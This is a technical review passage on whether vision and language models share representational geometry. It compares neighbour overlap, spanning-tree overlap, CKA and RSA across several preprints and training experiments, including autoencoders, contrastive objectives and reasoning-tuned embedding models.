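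CKNNA is local and uses numerical similarities, and its trend stayed at 0.87, but this does not settle the matter because it is nearly the same evidence as the trend of neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues select the shared neighbours before centring the matrix. For vectors of length 1, the similarities between neighbours are then mostly positive and of comparable size, so the score is close to a count of shared neighbours.

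Gröger and colleagues suggest that different objectives and architectures stretch distances differently while keeping their order. This would be the monotone distortion from the theory sections, which lowers CKA without changing any neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested for it in 136 pairs of vision and language models. They fitted the squared distances of one model to those of the other, first with an affine function and then with any function that never decreases. The second fit explained a median of an additional 0.04% of the discrepancy at mid depth and 0.12% at the last layer. No pair reached 10%, the threshold they had set in advance for a real distortion.

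Across the whole evaluation set, then, these models order distances differently, and a curved relation between their distance scales does not explain the difference. The fit is much less informative about near neighbours. At $k=10$ they make up about 1% of all pairs, so a distortion confined to them would hardly affect the total. The fit also uses one function for all inputs, whereas neighbour overlap stays the same even if each input's distances follow their own function.

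The affine part of the fit can also hide a distortion. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between two different inputs keeps the distances in the same order, but it adds a multiple of the centring matrix $H$ to the centred Gram matrix, which can change ordinary CKA. The constant doesn't affect debiased CKA when all vectors have length 1, so comparing the two versions on the same layers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the constant.

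## Observed models: larger evaluation sets, spanning trees and distance agreement

The evidence that vision and language models share near neighbours comes almost entirely from tests with $k=10$ on about a thousand inputs, so each neighbourhood is about 1% of the evaluation set. In their April 2026 preprint, Koepke and colleagues ask whether a neighbourhood of that size is local. Two networks can share neighbours in a small set because the set contains nothing closer, as in their example of the car photograph.

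### From a thousand inputs to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries and searched for their neighbours in ever larger sets. The largest were a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The table gives the overlap between the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbour overlap | $n=1{,}024$ | $n=15$ million |
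|---|---|---|
| $k=10$ | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| $k=1$ | 0.058 | 0.001 |

At $k=1$, about 59 of the 1,024 queries had the same nearest neighbour in both models in the small set, and about one did in the large set. Even these figures overstate the agreement, because most of the matches left in the large sets were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same photograph with a slightly different crop. With $k=n/100$, which gives 10,000 neighbours per query in the set of a million, the overlap stayed roughly constant as the set grew.

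Same-modality pairs of models show that overlap at fixed $k$ doesn't have to collapse as the evaluation set grows. At $k=1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 kept 0.35 to 0.45. These are easy comparisons, since the models in each pair come from the same family. DINOv2 and CLIP are a better control because they are trained differently, and their overlap was lower. No same-modality pair lost more than half its overlap, while the overlap between vision and language models fell by a factor of about 50.

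Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The overlap still fell as the sets grew when they chose the best layers again for each set size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the overlap at every set size but did not stop the fall. Comparisons of text with video and with audio, on sets of up to 100,000 inputs, gave the same pattern.

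How much neighbour overlap rises with language-model quality also depends on neighbourhood size. With a million inputs, the rise largely disappeared at $k=10$ and returned at $k=n/100$. Scores at $k=10$ are all so low that differences between models are bound to shrink, so a rank correlation would be a better test of whether stronger models still score higher. But the published evidence for the rise applies to neighbourhoods of about 1% of the evaluation set.

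Even at that size, the rise may not continue. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to overlap against benchmark performance for the 19 older language models, then used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer ones on the original 1,024 inputs. For four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. For two benchmarks of language prediction and common sense, it had some predictive value, but not when they examined base models and models with further training separately. The newer models' calibrated RSA and CKA scores did not follow the lines fitted to the older models on any of the six benchmarks. The vision networks stayed the same throughout, and their limits may partly explain the plateau.

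### Many captions for one image

Overlap at fixed $k$ can also fall when an evaluation set includes several images per caption or several captions per image, regardless of how finely two networks agree. The usual evaluation sets pair each image with exactly one caption, although an image has many possible captions and a caption fits many images. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this with two collections, one with 12 generated images for each text prompt and one with 11 generated captions for each real image. The overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added the extra images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added the extra captions.

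Much of this fall comes from how the measure counts neighbours. With 12 images per prompt, an image's ten nearest neighbours are mostly drawn from the 11 other images made from its prompt. In the language model, those 11 images have the same vector as the query because they share its text. The procedure excludes these copies, so all ten neighbours there come from other prompts. When images from the same prompt fill all ten places in the first list, the two lists have nothing in common, even if exactly the same prompts are similar in both models.

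RSA and CKA on the same vectors hardly changed. With extra images, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the fall in neighbour overlap as a limitation of that measure, not as evidence against convergence. The situation is also common in natural data, as about a quarter of the images in their Wikipedia collection had more than one caption.

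Their alternative, variable-$k$ overlap, fixes the radius of each neighbourhood instead of the number of neighbours. It starts by finding a query's $k_{\mathrm{ref}}$-th nearest neighbour among the other queries, separately in each network. The similarity to that neighbour becomes the threshold, $\beta_i^A$ in network A and $\beta_i^B$ in network B. Every input in the larger set that is at least this similar to the query then counts as a neighbour:

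$$\mathcal A_i=\{j:\ \mathrm{sim}_A(i,j)\ge\beta_i^A\},\qquad \mathcal B_i=\{j:\ \mathrm{sim}_B(i,j)\ge\beta_i^B\}$$

These two sets can differ in size, so the score is their Jaccard overlap, averaged over the queries. The thresholds stay fixed because the queries never change. If $k_{\mathrm{ref}}=10$ and the evaluation set grows from 1,000 to 49,000 inputs, each neighbourhood grows to roughly 490 inputs. When images have several captions, the measure counts images instead of captions, so two captions of the same image count once.

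Variable-$k$ overlap stayed stable in both kinds of test, largely because of how it is defined. If the added inputs come from the same source as the queries, the intersection and the union grow in proportion, and their ratio tends to a constant for any pair of networks. With many captions per image, a query's own image can also count as a shared neighbour, which adds agreement that comes only from the pairing. A stable score is therefore evidence that the measure stays at one scale, not that the networks agree about finer distinctions.

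### The fall as a change of scale

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale that their crossing law describes. In their tests on nested sets of captioned photographs from COCO, the median overlap between vision and language models at $k=10$ fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384. They summarised each pair of models by the slope of log overlap against log $n$. A slope of −1 means that doubling the set halves the overlap, as happens with chance agreement. The last column below is calculated from these slopes.

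| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Median slope | Overlap left when $n$ grows 64-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 15 | −0.57 | 9% |
| Two vision networks | 10 | −0.21 | 42% |
| Pythia-410M from different random seeds | 4 | −0.01 | 96% |
| Chance | | −1.00 | 1.6% |

Part of the steep fall for vision and language comes from chance agreement in the smallest set. With 256 inputs and $k=10$, chance gives an overlap of 0.039. The chance-corrected median falls from about 0.054 to 0.008, a factor of seven instead of the uncorrected eleven.

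The overlap depended mainly on the ratio $k/n$. At the same ratio, the medians for $k=100$ were within 4% of those for $k=10$, while those for $k=1$ differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues present most of these results as measurements because their planned test of the crossing law never ran. They confirmed one preregistered prediction with sentence encoders (models built to give each sentence a single vector) instead of language models. At the same $k/n$, the overlap was again stable for $k=10$ and $k=100$.

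The two preprints agree that, as the evaluation set grows, overlap between vision and language models collapses at fixed $k$ but remains stable at fixed $k/n$. They also agree that overlap falls much less between models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues take the collapse as evidence against convergence, because models with a shared representation would have to agree on fine distinctions too. Shi and colleagues see no conflict between the scores on small and large sets, because they think the scores measure different properties of the same models.

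These interpretations are compatible, because a change of scale cannot lower the overlap by itself. Two identical networks would keep an overlap of 1 at every $n$, and the overlap for the Pythia pairs barely falls. The overlap between vision and language models collapses, so they must agree less about which inputs are very close than about which are moderately close, as Koepke and colleagues concluded.

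Koepke and colleagues also make the stronger suggestion that the local agreement that survived the earlier calibration and the global agreement that vanished reflect the same coarse overlap. This is harder to accept because, although a neighbourhood of 1% is coarse compared with ten inputs out of 15 million, the order of the pairs inside it still barely affects CKA. The same coarse categories may well contribute to both scores, but the scaling experiments do not test whether they explain both trends.

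### What vision and language models share on ImageNet

To find out what agreement remains, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images, whose 1,000 labelled classes allow separate comparisons within and between classes. The AI model Gemini wrote captions of different lengths for the images. As a reference, they measured how well two vision networks agree on the same images, and called this the vision ceiling. The table gives the agreement between vision and language as a share of that ceiling, after calibration.

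| Score | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pairs of images | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair) |

The shares depend on the choice of ceiling. RSA is about 0.95 between vision networks from the same family and about 0.82 between those from different families. A vision–language RSA of 0.55 is 58% of the first ceiling and 67% of the second. CKA and RSA are also on different scales, so 90% in one and 55% in the other are not directly comparable.

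The contrast between CKA and RSA comes from the directions of variation, or eigenmodes. Koepke and colleagues recomputed the scores using only the $j$ directions with the most variance in each network. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Linear CKA also peaked at three but then fell by only 0.01. Those three directions account for about 30% of the variance in each network but 80% of the weight in CKA, because CKA multiplies the variances of matching directions. Across 12 language models, each tested on individual images and on class averages, the peak was at three directions in 23 of the 24 cases.

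Each network's distances computed from only three directions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with its distances computed from all directions, so the remaining directions change the order of the distances a great deal. Two vision networks, or two language models, agreed almost as well with all directions as at their peak. The remaining directions therefore reflect structure rather than noise, and this finer arrangement is consistent within each kind of model but differs between the two kinds.

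One possible explanation is that the captions leave too much out. Longer captions raised agreement between vision and language, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions grew, and the original captions scored lower than any of the new ones. The short Wikipedia captions have therefore limited the scores in most of the vision–language comparisons so far.

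Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information rather than from incomplete captions. But they average each caption's token vectors into one, which may lose details from a 500-word caption. High agreement among language models doesn't rule this out, because all their vectors come from the same kind of averaging.

Their data also only partly support the summary that vision and language models agree on categories and diverge within them. Relative to the ceiling, agreement within classes is about as high as agreement between class averages. The largest gap is in RSA over all pairs, and only about 0.1% of those pairs come from the same class, because there are 15 images from each of 1,000 classes. Most of the disagreement is therefore over distances between individual images from different classes. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach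 may be close to photographs of boats in one model and far from them in another, even if both models place the average dog in the same position.

The number of images per class also affects neighbour overlap between vision networks. With one image per class, the overlap at $k=10$ ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 across pairs of networks. With 20 per class, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, because all ten neighbours could come from the query's own class in every network. Once each class had enough images, adding more hardly changed the overlap.

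### Shared links with matching lengths

In their September 2026 preprint, You and colleagues apply their distinction between scale and kind of information to pretrained models. They start with neighbour overlap at $k=10$ and spanning-tree overlap, then also require the lengths of the same links to match.

They first divide all distances in each network by the 90th percentile. Each shared link between inputs $i$ and $j$ then gets the weight

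$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j)-\log\tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)=\left(\frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the rescaled distances and $\tau$ is the tolerance. A link of the same length in both networks has weight 1 at any tolerance. A very large $\tau$ gives every shared link a weight near 1, which restores the ordinary overlap, and a small $\tau$ leaves only links whose lengths match almost exactly.

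The comparison covers 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia inputs. Each score is the maximum over layers, calibrated by shuffling. Without weights, every pair scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The next table gives the share of the average score that remained once the lengths had to match.

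| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one network | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The local and global scores fell at nearly the same rate, so You and colleagues argue that the important contrast is between links and lengths. But the fall itself is weak evidence about these models. Once the tolerance $\tau$ is much smaller than the typical mismatch, the number of links that still match is roughly proportional to $\tau$. Any two networks with a smooth spread of mismatches would therefore lose about nine tenths of the score each time the tolerance became ten times stricter.

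In the first row, a retention of 85.6% at $\tau=1$ means that, for a typical shared neighbour, the shorter of the two rescaled lengths is about 86% of the longer. This could reflect real agreement, or neighbour distances could simply vary little in either network. Shuffling the lengths among the shared links would distinguish the two explanations. The calibration can't distinguish them because it shuffles the inputs, which removes most of the shared links along with their lengths. For the same reason, a weighted score above chance may only show that the models share more links than they would with shuffled inputs.

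That limitation matters at the strictest tolerance, $\tau=0.0001$, where 89.7% of model pairs still had above-chance neighbour overlap, but only 40.2% had above-chance tree overlap. You et al. interpret this as a difference between scales. A simpler explanation may be that there are only 1,023 tree links, compared with 10,240 neighbour relations, and therefore far fewer links that can match by chance.

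You et al. regard the trend with model size as more important evidence than the average score. The table gives the rank correlation between size and score within model families, averaged over the comparisons.

| Size of | Score | No weights | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Neighbour overlap | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Language model | Tree overlap | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
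| Vision network | Neighbour overlap | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Vision network | Tree overlap | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.17 |

Multiplying all scores by the same factor leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so these declines do not follow from the falling average. Permutation tests confirmed that all four trends weakened between $\tau=1$ and the strictest tolerance. At the strictest tolerance, however, each score depends on a few chance matches, and this noise alone would weaken a trend.

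At $\tau=0.1$, where many more links contribute, the trend with language-model size is about half as strong as without weights, while the trend with vision-network size is almost unchanged. Larger language models thus share more neighbours with vision networks without matching their distances comparably better. Larger vision networks improve on both, so the general conclusion that distances converge much less than links is incomplete.

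The overall pattern was similar when You and colleagues rescaled the distances by other percentiles, compared cosine similarities instead, or estimated distances along a curved surface. It also appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models. These checks make it unlikely that the choice of distance produced the result, but they all use the same weighting, so the points about luck and noise also apply to them.

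The ImageNet results raise another problem for the contrast between links and lengths. RSA with Spearman correlation gives the largest gap between vision and language, even though it uses only the order of the lengths. The models therefore differ in which of two pairs of inputs is closer, as well as in the numerical scale of their distances.

### How global is the spanning tree?

The claim that relations converge globally depends on tree overlap, but every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs of vision and language models on the Wikipedia inputs and found that these links made up a median of 87.5% of the shared tree links at middle layers and 88.9% at the last layer. On a larger set of 2,047 inputs, tree overlap was typically only 1.20 times the neighbour overlap at $k=1$ at middle layers and 1.32 times at the last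 layer.

The correlation of 0.968 is much weaker evidence for global agreement than it seems, because both scores depend on close neighbours. A model pair that shares more close neighbours will tend to score higher on both.

Nearest-neighbour links make up 84% to 85% of each tree, so they would dominate the shared links even if the models agreed equally well on every kind of link. The figure of 88% is therefore compatible with agreement beyond nearest neighbours. The other links, the bridges, make up about 15% of each tree and 11% to 12.5% of the shared links. Based on these medians, the models share bridges at roughly 70% to 80% of the rate at which they share nearest-neighbour links.

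Shi and colleagues also compared the number of shared bridges with the number after shuffling. It was above chance in 93% of pairs at middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer, so there is real agreement beyond nearest neighbours. Whether this agreement grows with model size is unknown. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the last layer was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.23 after correction for multiple tests. Convergence requires growth, so the claim that it extends to the global scale is unproven.

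Even the bridges mostly test moderately close relations. A tree on 1,024 inputs with this share of nearest-neighbour links has about 160 bridges, which join about 160 groups of six or seven inputs on average. Only the last few merges connect large parts of the evaluation set. Counting agreement on those merges separately, without requiring the same individual inputs at the ends of each link, would test global relations better.

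### What local and global mean for these models

In these experiments, the "global" tree overlap mostly compares structure at a finer scale than the "local" neighbour overlap. Most tree links join an input to its single nearest neighbour, whereas neighbour overlap at $k=10$ counts any of the nearest ten. Tree overlap should therefore fall in larger evaluation sets, much as neighbour overlap at $k=1$ does.

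The word "global" is also imprecise when applied to CKA and RSA. Both use all pairs of images, but CKA puts most of its weight on three directions, while RSA also depends on the many smaller ones, where vision and language models differ. Global agreement can therefore be high under CKA and low under RSA without contradiction.

It is more informative to state the neighbourhood fraction for an overlap, the share of weight in the leading directions for CKA, and the number of shared bridges for a tree. The agreement between vision and language models is high along a few broad directions, modest for the nearest 1% of inputs, and almost absent for the nearest ten inputs out of 15 million. Agreement weakens gradually as the distinctions become finer, and no particular point separates local from global agreement.

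## Training experiments: what makes networks agree locally but not globally

Training experiments can show which difference makes two networks share neighbours but not distances, because they change one thing at a time. Comparing pretrained vision and language models cannot show this, since they differ in data, size, design and training objective all at once. Shi and colleagues ran two sets of training experiments, each starting with a model simple enough for exact predictions and then moving to image networks.

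### A stretch that the output layer can undo

The simplest model is a linear autoencoder. An encoder matrix $E$ compresses each input from 16 numbers to 4, and a decoder matrix $F$ tries to reconstruct the input from those 4:

$$\hat x = F E x$$

The four numbers are the representation. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ by $VE$ and $F$ by $FV^{-1}$ leaves every reconstruction the same, because the two changes cancel. The loss depends only on the reconstructions, so it is the same for every $V$, however much data there is.

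The choice of $V$ affects neighbours as well as distances. Suppose one run represents each input with two numbers and places p, q and r at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. In another run, the second number is half as large, and the decoder doubles it to compensate. The outputs are identical, but r is now 0.75 from p instead of 1.5, so it replaces q as p's nearest neighbour.

Since the data do not determine $V$, the training procedure does. Under gradient flow, which means training in infinitely small steps, the matrix $EE^\top - F^\top F$ keeps its initial value throughout. At the best reconstruction, the decoder has to shrink whatever the encoder stretches. If the encoder multiplies squared distances along some direction by $\mu$, the eigenvalues of the two terms are therefore $\mu$ and $1/\mu$. With $c$ for the matching eigenvalue of the initial difference,

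$$\mu-\frac1\mu=c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu=\frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}$$

For $c=3$ the encoder multiplies squared distances by 3.3, and for $c=-3$ by 0.30. The initial weights are random, so two runs end up stretching distances differently no matter how many samples they use.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of all squared weights, removes this freedom. The penalty for each direction is proportional to $\mu+1/\mu$, which is smallest at $\mu=1$. All runs then settle on the same distances, apart from a slight shrinkage of the weaker directions. Forcing the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder (tied weights) has a similar effect, as does starting from tiny weights, which makes $c$ nearly 0.

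Shi and colleagues tested this on 48 pairs of runs at each of three sample sizes (256, 4,096 and 65,536) and on 500 pairs with unlimited data. They compared the runs on 256 separate inputs. They counted a pair as agreeing on neighbours if its overlap at $k=10$ was at least 0.95, on CKA if the score was at least 0.99, and on distances if these were nearly equal after rescaling. With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, no pair met any of the three criteria at any sample size or with unlimited data. With weight decay, tied weights or tiny initial weights, at least 47 of 48 pairs met all three with 4,096 or more samples. At 256 samples, no pair agreed on neighbours or distances under any procedure.

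Ordinary optimisers fell in between. The table gives the number of agreeing pairs out of 500 with unlimited data.

| Training procedure | Neighbours | Distances | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 164 | 12 | 322 |
| Adam | 13 | 0 | 172 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | at least 488 | at least 488 | at least 488 |

One part of the forecast was that the average disagreement at 65,536 samples would lie within the 95% interval for unlimited data, but the average fell just outside it for distances and CKA. This miss matters little because, according to the plan, the test had only a 46% chance of passing even if the true averages were equal.

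The autoencoder's distances can differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the data, but its neighbours changed too, so it doesn't produce local agreement without global agreement. An input is certain to keep its ten nearest neighbours only if the ratio of its eleventh squared distance to its tenth exceeds the relative stretch between the runs, and the eleventh is typically a few percent larger than the tenth. Among 3,972 pairs trained in eight ways, none met the neighbour criterion while missing the CKA criterion. With the two ordinary optimisers, many pairs met the CKA criterion but missed the neighbour criterion. The thresholds partly explain this, because many neighbours can change even when CKA is 0.99.

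### The same freedom in an image classifier

Shi and colleagues then trained classifiers on CIFAR-5m, which contains millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The last part of each network was linear and reduced the features to nine numbers before mapping them to the outputs, so the nine numbers had the same freedom as the autoencoder's four. The table gives the number of agreeing pairs, out of 96, for networks trained on 250,000 images.

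| Last part of the network | Neighbours | Distances | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 96 | 65 | 73 |
| With weight decay | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Under a very loose neighbour criterion, the first row looks like the pattern in question, with neighbours shared but not distances. By that criterion, it also contradicts the forecast that neighbours would disagree too. Shi and colleagues had set each tolerance at the largest disagreement between the outputs of pilot runs, which allowed an overlap as low as 0.16. In these networks, the outputs of two runs shared only about 19% of their ten nearest neighbours on average.

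The distance result also depended on the tolerance. In a second experiment, with new runs and a tolerance about 6% stricter, 5 of 96 pairs without weight decay agreed on distances, compared with 65 in the first. The forecast that tiny initial weights would work as well as weight decay also failed in the first experiment, where 82 of 96 pairs agreed on distances.

Comparing the nine numbers with the outputs of the same two runs avoids relying on the tolerance. Without weight decay, distances differed more between the two runs in the nine numbers than in the outputs, by about a tenth and in all 96 pairs. Differences in neighbours were nearly the same in both. Weight decay removed the extra difference in distances. This is evidence that a linear output layer can add differences in distance without reducing agreement on neighbours, which Shi and colleagues propose as one possible explanation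 for the pattern in pretrained models.

The effect is small, however, and in the second experiment 71% of the extra disagreement came from a stretch common to all runs rather than from stretches that differed between runs. A common stretch can increase the disagreement between two runs if it enlarges directions in which they already differ.

### Two objectives that learn the same order

A different training objective could also change distances without changing which inputs are neighbours. Contrastive learning trains a network to place paired inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, closer together than unrelated inputs. The InfoNCE loss trains the network to pick out an input's partner from a list of candidates. The spectral contrastive loss falls as partners become more similar and rises with the squared similarity between unrelated inputs.

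Let $r$ be how many times more often two inputs occur as partners than chance would predict. In an idealised model, InfoNCE learns similarities that grow with $\log r$, while the spectral loss learns similarities proportional to $r$ itself. Both increase with $r$, so the two learners rank all pairs of inputs in the same order. If $D$ is a squared distance under InfoNCE and $t$ is the temperature, a setting of that loss, the matching squared distance under the spectral loss is

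$$2\left(1-e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

This is the monotone distortion from the theory section on CKA, with $\beta=1/t$, so it lowers CKA without changing neighbours. At $t=0.3$, squared distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 become 0.57, 1.62 and 1.93, which reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest from 10 to 3.4.

The derivation assumes that each learner can represent any table of similarities and finds the exact minimum of its loss. Shi and colleagues built a model of 256 inputs that meets these conditions and compared 96 pairs of learners at each sample size. With up to 268 million examples, no pair agreed exactly on the order of the 28 distances among eight test inputs. At about 17 billion examples, 94 of the 96 pairs did, close to the forecast. At about a trillion examples, CKA had settled at 0.86, and undoing the formula above removed nearly all of the difference in distances. All nine main predictions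 held, but two secondary ones failed.

The sample sizes are enormous because an identical order is a strict requirement. The two learners agree on the order of far distances as well as near ones, so Spearman RSA, a global score, would also reach 1. The model thus explains how neighbours can match when numerical distances don't, but not how networks can agree on the order of distances locally and disagree on it globally.

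In real networks the forecast failed at the first step. Shi and colleagues trained 64 CIFAR-5m networks with each objective at each of two sample sizes and compared them on 2,048 new images. All 64 pairs with different objectives disagreed on neighbours, spanning trees and the order of distances, as well as on CKA. The table compares their neighbour overlap at $k=10$ with that of the idealised learners. (The evaluation sets have different sizes, so only values in the same row are comparable.)

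| | Both InfoNCE | Both spectral | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised model, about a million examples | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-5m networks, 500,000 images | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Changing the objective hardly affected neighbours in the idealised model, but in the networks it removed more than half of the neighbour overlap. Fitting the best increasing function from one network's distances to the other's, instead of a straight line, reduced the remaining disagreement by only 15%, whereas the forecast was for at least half. Even using InfoNCE at two temperatures, which should have changed only the scale, gave different neighbours in all 64 pairs.

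The networks broke several of the theorem's conditions. The spectral loss diverged until Shi and colleagues forced all vectors to length 1, and each training image had only its own altered copy as a partner. The layer may also have been too narrow, because applying the exact distortion to the InfoNCE similarities gave a participation ratio above 300, and a layer of 128 neurons cannot have a ratio above 128. The spectral networks had a ratio of about 12, lower than the 68 of the InfoNCE networks at the lower temperature. Whatever the cause, changing the objective changed which inputs the networks treated as similar. A monotone distortion also explained almost none of the disagreement among the pretrained vision and language models.

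### Reasoning training and the opposite pattern

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* compares base language models with versions that have had further training in reasoning. It adapts both into embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector. Both adaptations use the same InfoNCE recipe and about 1.6 million examples, so only the starting point differs.

The two kinds of reasoning training were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which it gets a reward whenever a checker confirms its answer. On three text-embedding benchmarks, models with and without the reinforcement learning differed by at most 0.7 points.

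To see what had changed inside the models, the preprint compared their vectors for individual tokens of worked mathematics problems at every layer. CKA was high between a model and its version trained with reinforcement learning, and contrastive training raised it further. CKA was much lower between a model and its supervised fine-tuned version. The next table gives the Jaccard form of neighbour overlap, averaged over layers, for the main example of each kind of comparison.

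| Pair of models | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, before contrastive training | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| The same pair, after contrastive training | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| Reinforcement learning, before contrastive training | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| The same pair, after contrastive training | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 |

A Jaccard score of 0.484 means that the two models share at most about 65% of each token's ten nearest neighbours. The preprint concludes that reinforcement learning preserves global geometry but irreversibly reorganises local geometry. This reverses the vision–language pattern, in which neighbour overlap held up better than CKA after calibration.

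High CKA with moderate neighbour overlap does not show that training acted specifically on local structure, because any modest change to a network changes neighbours more easily than it changes CKA. The change during contrastive training doesn't look especially local either, because overlap fell more at $k=50$ than at $k=5$.

"Irreversible" is also too strong. The contrastive loss was not designed to restore the original neighbours, and the preprint tested only one training recipe. It used three random seeds to train the embedding models, but its neighbour tables do not compare seeds of the same model. If two seeds of the same model also had an overlap near 0.47, the starting point would not explain the remaining difference.

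### Topology as an input and as a training loss

Researchers can introduce topology into training through the data or the loss. In *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?* (2022), McGuire, Jackson and colleagues did so through the data, training some networks on ordinary images and others on persistence images, which represent a picture's barcode as a grid of numbers. One data set contained the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8, which have one, zero and two holes. The other contained three kinds of texture.

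CKA was generally lower between networks trained on different kinds of input than between networks trained on the same kind. McGuire and colleagues also stitched pairs of networks together, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small trainable layer. At some middle layers, stitched pairs trained on different kinds of input classified digits as accurately as pairs trained only on persistence images. The representations could therefore differ in geometry and still contain much of the information needed for the task.

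This early study gives little evidence about local and global agreement because it used no neighbour measure. Its topology also describes the holes in each picture, whereas RTD and spanning trees describe how a network arranges many pictures relative to one another.

A topological loss acts on that arrangement directly. McGuire and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2020 that added such terms to autoencoders to preserve topological features in the compressed representation. RTD-Lite could serve the same purpose. Its formula suggests that if no two distances are equal and the loss reaches exactly zero in both directions, the two spanning trees have the same links at the same lengths. Every input then has the same nearest neighbour in both networks.

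The loss puts much weaker constraints on the distances outside the tree. The ring and the line from the turntable example have an RTD-Lite of zero before rescaling and nearly identical neighbours, but a CKA of only 0.43. Training with such a loss could therefore produce networks that agree locally but not globally. Testing this would require measuring CKA and neighbour overlap at several values of $k$ in networks trained with and without the loss.

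### When only the neurons change places

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, reports a training change that barely affects RSA and CKA scores. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a loss that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond alike. The stronger this loss, the more the neurons formed separate groups of specialists. The table gives the similarity to a network trained without this loss.

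| Strength of the added loss | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | Similarity of neuron arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.28 |

The last column uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within two clouds of points and doesn't require a known matching between their points. The main comparison used 20 seeds at strength 10. CKA with the baseline averaged 0.976 for both ordinary and clustered networks, and RSA and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly either. All three scores fell at strength 50, so they are at least somewhat sensitive to the loss.

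Bertram and colleagues describe the result as blindness to topology, by which they mean the topology of the neurons. They compare the columns of a representation, one for each neuron, whereas RSA, CKA, neighbour overlap and RTD all compare its rows, one for each input.

Rotating a representation can change its columns without changing any distance between rows. Suppose two neurons respond to images of zeros with $(1,0)$ and to images of ones with $(0,1)$, so each neuron responds to only one digit. After a 45-degree rotation, the responses are $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$. Both neurons now respond to both digits, but the two points are still 1.41 apart.

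RTD computed on inputs would miss such a change, just as CKA does. Bertram and colleagues did not test RTD or neighbour overlap.

The neuron arrangement may still affect how a network works. The clustered networks used more class-specific pathways and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%). But the added loss also sharpened the neurons' responses and changed their connections, so the experiment doesn't show that the arrangement alone caused these differences.
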